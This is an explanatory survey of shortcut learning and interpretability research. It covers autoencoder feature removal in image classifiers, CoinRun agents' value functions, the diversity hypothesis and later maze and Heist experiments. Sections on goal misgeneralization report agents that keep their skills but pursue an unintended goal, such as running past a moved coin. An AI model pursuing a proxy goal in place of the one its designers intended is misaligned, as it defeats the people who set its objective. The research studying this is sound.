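On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso's search took 107 seconds and SHIFT's took 908. These times exclude the manual work of judging the selected features, of which CircuitLasso had 59 and SHIFT had 71. At a minute per feature, judging would take about an hour with either method, and the faster search would save only 13 minutes.

The keyword method is a strong alternative on the larger model. It also relies on a person who knows the goal, but that person lists what is relevant instead of looking for what is irrelevant. It needs no autoencoder, but it would not reveal which unwanted signal the original classifier used.

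### Patches, backgrounds and graffiti

The same approach can work on images. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a network's second-to-last layer and calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the presence of a known shortcut. They then set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, without changing the classifier's weights.

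The researchers tested this on skin photographs with coloured patches, like those Le and colleagues used, and on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy when they had only 25 labelled pictures from each of the four groups, with deep feature reweighting in the last column.

| Network and pictures | Original | Features removed | Last layer retrained |
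|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| AlexNet, skin | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| AlexNet, birds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The skin result for ResNet-50 is striking because Le and colleagues had gained only three percentage points by disconnecting the patch-sensitive units of ResNet-18. An autoencoder may separate the patch from the lesion better than individual units do, although the two studies used different networks. The benefit was less consistent for AlexNet, an older design. Retraining its last layer worked better on the birds, and on the skin pictures with at least 100 labels per group.

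Patches and benign growths tend to appear together, so choosing features by their correlation with patches risks removing features that respond to the disease. Ahsan and colleagues partly tested this by using only labelled pictures of benign growths, with and without patches, so that a feature's correlation with the patch could not come from the difference between benign and malignant growths. Worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 was 74.3%, almost the same as when they used all four groups.

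Their method needs someone to name the shortcut first. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead traces the features behind a network's answer for a single picture, and a person then picks out the suspicious ones, as in SHIFT. For "freight car", one of the top contributing features responded to graffiti. The researchers classed it as spurious and ablated it. Real freight cars often have graffiti, so a user who only wanted to find as many freight cars as possible might have kept the feature.

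## A game-playing agent trained on too few levels

Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of examples, an agent that learns a video game generates its own data by playing, but its designers still choose the levels. If those levels share a regularity that other levels lack, the agent can come to depend on it, much as a classifier can depend on a watermark.

### CoinRun and its value function

CoinRun is a simple game in which the player runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, past buzzsaws, moving enemies and pits of lava. A program generates the levels at random, so the supply is practically unlimited. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game and then studied how it worked. The network has no memory and receives one small picture of part of the level at a time.

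It has two outputs. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each possible action, such as moving right or jumping. The value function, or critic, estimates the reward still to come, and training uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The only reward is for reaching the coin, and it counts for slightly less with every step the agent takes to get there. If the agent has probability *p* of reaching the coin and would need *T* more steps, the value as a share of the full reward is

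*V* = *p* × 0.999ᵀ

An agent that is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps therefore has a value of about 0.90. The value function shapes the policy during training but is not used to choose actions during play.

After about two billion steps of training, the agent failed only about one level in 200.

### Finding object detectors

The researchers used integrated gradients to divide the value among the activations of a middle layer. If *F*(*h*) is the value that the network computes from that layer's activations *h*, the scores add up to

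*F*(*h*) − *F*(0)

where *F*(0) is the value when all the activations are zero. The layer has 32 channels, each of which is a grid of activations covering the picture, so even one picture yields a great many scores.

To group the scores, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation. They collected the scores from a few thousand pictures in a table *A*, with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each channel, and looked for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

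*A* ≈ *WH*

Each row of *H* is a mix of channels, and *W* records how strongly each mix is present at each position. Attribution scores can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

Suppose a table lists the scores of three channels at three positions, with one row per position: (3, 1, 0), (6, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 4). The second row is twice the first, so multiples of two mixes, (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), reproduce the whole table. If the first two positions show buzzsaws and the third shows an enemy, a researcher would call the mixes a buzzsaw detector and an enemy detector.

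In the real network, the main mixes responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. They also explained some of the network's errors. For example, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown curve in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin detector.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test whether the network used these detectors, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received anything along a chosen direction. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

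| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit caused the failures you would expect from the detector's name, and few others. Collisions with right-moving enemies rose, perhaps because enemies can turn round. The researchers had found the directions by studying the value function, but the collisions show that the policy used them too.

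The blindness was only partial. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network hit them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the direction therefore produced only about 39% of the extra failures that complete blindness would cause:

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 0.39

Further edits raised this to about 50% at most before they harmed the agent's other abilities. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the factorisation missed.

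### Memorising 100 levels

Hilton and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. The true value also rises as the coin gets closer, but a picture of part of a level doesn't show how far away the coin is. The network had apparently memorised which backgrounds appeared at which stage of its training levels.

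Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training encourages this. They compare two levels of another game, Ninja, that start in the same situation but have different backgrounds. The best first move is the same in both, but a trained agent needed 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other, so the values of their starting positions differ. A network can predict both values accurately only by using something like the background. The value estimate rose almost in a straight line during a level in an agent trained on 200 levels, but not in one trained on 10,000. Agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but played new levels better.

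*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar shortcut in an agent trained on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog. Heatmaps highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds, which change as the player advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, could still reach the target score in training. When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, scores on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

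### The diversity hypothesis

To see how the number of levels affected what a network learned, Hilton and colleagues tried seven different numbers and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then rated the interpretability of eight features in each network, based on whether a feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table shows averages over both networks and all four sets of ratings.

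| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so performance in training gave no hint of these differences.

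Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis to explain the pattern. It holds that people can usually interpret a network's features at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. A network can memorise data that vary little instead of learning general features, but memorising stops working once the data vary enough, and a detector for buzzsaws in any position becomes useful.

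The network's layers fit this idea. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the clearest features were in the layer that located objects. The game draws its objects from a small set of images, and the features in earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised colour patterns. But when the researchers randomly generated new object images, one of their standard tools for visualising features still produced only clouds of colour.

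They called the hypothesis "highly unproven" and their ratings mainly illustrative. The raters did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of the value curve. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The ratings varied widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, the two researchers' ratings were 52.5% and 8.75%.

### What more levels can fix

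Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much worse an agent can do on new levels. If *n* is the number of training levels and *I* is how much information the actor's internal representation contains about which level it is in, then

average training reward − average reward on all levels ≤ √(2*D*²*I* / *n*)

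where *D* is twice the largest possible reward. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points, so *D* = 20, and the representation identifies the level perfectly, so *I* = ln *n*. With 100 levels, the reward could fall by up to 6.1 points. With 100,000 levels, it could fall by only 0.3.

Results from Garcin and colleagues also support Raileanu and Fergus's explanation. When they gave the actor and the critic separate networks instead of a shared one, the actor's representation contained 20% less information about which level the agent was playing, and the critic's contained 35% more. Predicting value therefore seems to require more memorising than choosing actions does.

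The limit applies only if the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so no number of its levels can show whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. As with invariant training, variety helps only if it includes the relevant feature, which here is the coin's position.

### Moving the coin

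Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal.

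The agents sometimes got the coin because it was in their path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a program that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. Langosco and colleagues' agents also missed the coin slightly less often than agents would if it were invisible, so the coin may have had a small effect on their behavior.

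Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In the earlier bird calculation, the ideal predictor followed the more reliable cue. Here that cue is the coin, because it always brings the reward, while the right-hand end no longer predicts the reward perfectly once a few coins are elsewhere.

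But reliability does not explain everything. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. They still relied on location when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner, until that region was quite large.

The same group tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it also ran past moved coins. This is surprising because the network has a coin detector that raises the value. But Hilton and colleagues had edited the network to test its buzzsaw and enemy detectors, but not its coin detector. They also warned that attribution can be arbitrary when two things always appear together. If the value should rise by 2% at the end of a level, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall behind it, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for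 the wall.

The name "coin detector" may also have been too broad. When Langosco's group repeated the factorisation on levels with moved coins, no single feature detected coins regardless of their surroundings. Several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The group found these results inconclusive, and refitting the factorisation to new pictures could itself have changed the features.

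### A rule about actions

Langosco and colleagues found that the critic and the actor had learned different shortcuts. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no detectable difference, so the critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the end wall.

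The researchers then let the agent pass through that wall. If the actor had learned to go to the wall, the agent should have stopped there or come back. It passed through and kept moving right all 114 times, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor seems to have learned to move right rather than to look for a place or an object.

Such a rule could be almost invisible to the tools described so far. Suppose the policy's score for moving right is

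score = 3 − 5 × (buzzsaw directly ahead)

The 3 is a constant built into the weights, so it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Integrated gradients divides up only the difference between the score and what the score would be if all activations were zero. With no buzzsaw ahead, both scores are 3, so the difference is zero and the heatmap is blank, even though the agent almost always moves right. Ablating the buzzsaw detector wouldn't remove the 3 either.

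An agent with this policy would be taking a shortcut without having a shortcut feature. It would not need to detect coins, and it would not need to detect the artifact either, because no single picture shows that the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. Similarly, if the answer to every question put to Clever Hans had been seven, he could have learned to tap seven times without watching anyone.

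Nobody has found such a constant in a real CoinRun agent, and the policy may instead respond to something in the picture, such as open ground to the right. An investigator can still expose the rule by moving the coin or opening the wall, without locating it inside the network.

### Later work on CoinRun and mazes

Later attempts to interpret networks trained on CoinRun have had mixed results. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the game's reward. They did well on ordinary test data but badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar situations. Interpretability tools showed that the networks did not adequately represent the relevant features, but did not reveal what they were computing instead. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares heatmaps for five kinds of agent, but each trained on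 only 10 levels, so memorised features are likely.

Mazes have given clearer results, perhaps because an agent can't solve them by always moving in one direction. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco's agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them, and did so more often when the cheese was close to the point where the routes split.

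In a middle layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

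The tendency to go to the corner was harder to remove. Mini and colleagues computed a direction by comparing the activations for a maze with those for a version whose top right point was higher. Adding this direction made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The tendency may be partly a rule about actions, or the network may store the same information elsewhere.

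Another maze experiment shows how easily people can misidentify what an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the result varied with the random starting point of training, and traced an apparent preference for shape to the colour channel that the network used to find its goal. Yellow on a screen is a mix of red and green light, so an agent that looks only for red light would treat the red line like the yellow one, and an observer might conclude that it had learned the shape.

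*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes an agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels of the maze game Heist. In every level with all three keys, the agent had to collect them in the order blue, green, red. When tested in a maze without locks, where it could go to any key first, it still took the blue one first 93% of the time. As with the coin, unlimited levels did not help, because the order never varied.

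Training on so many levels did not produce a separate detector for each key in the later layers either. The same channels responded to all the keys, at different strengths, and sparse autoencoders did not separate them. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time. Most of these results come from one saved version of one agent, and such a large change may not work the way the network normally chooses a key.
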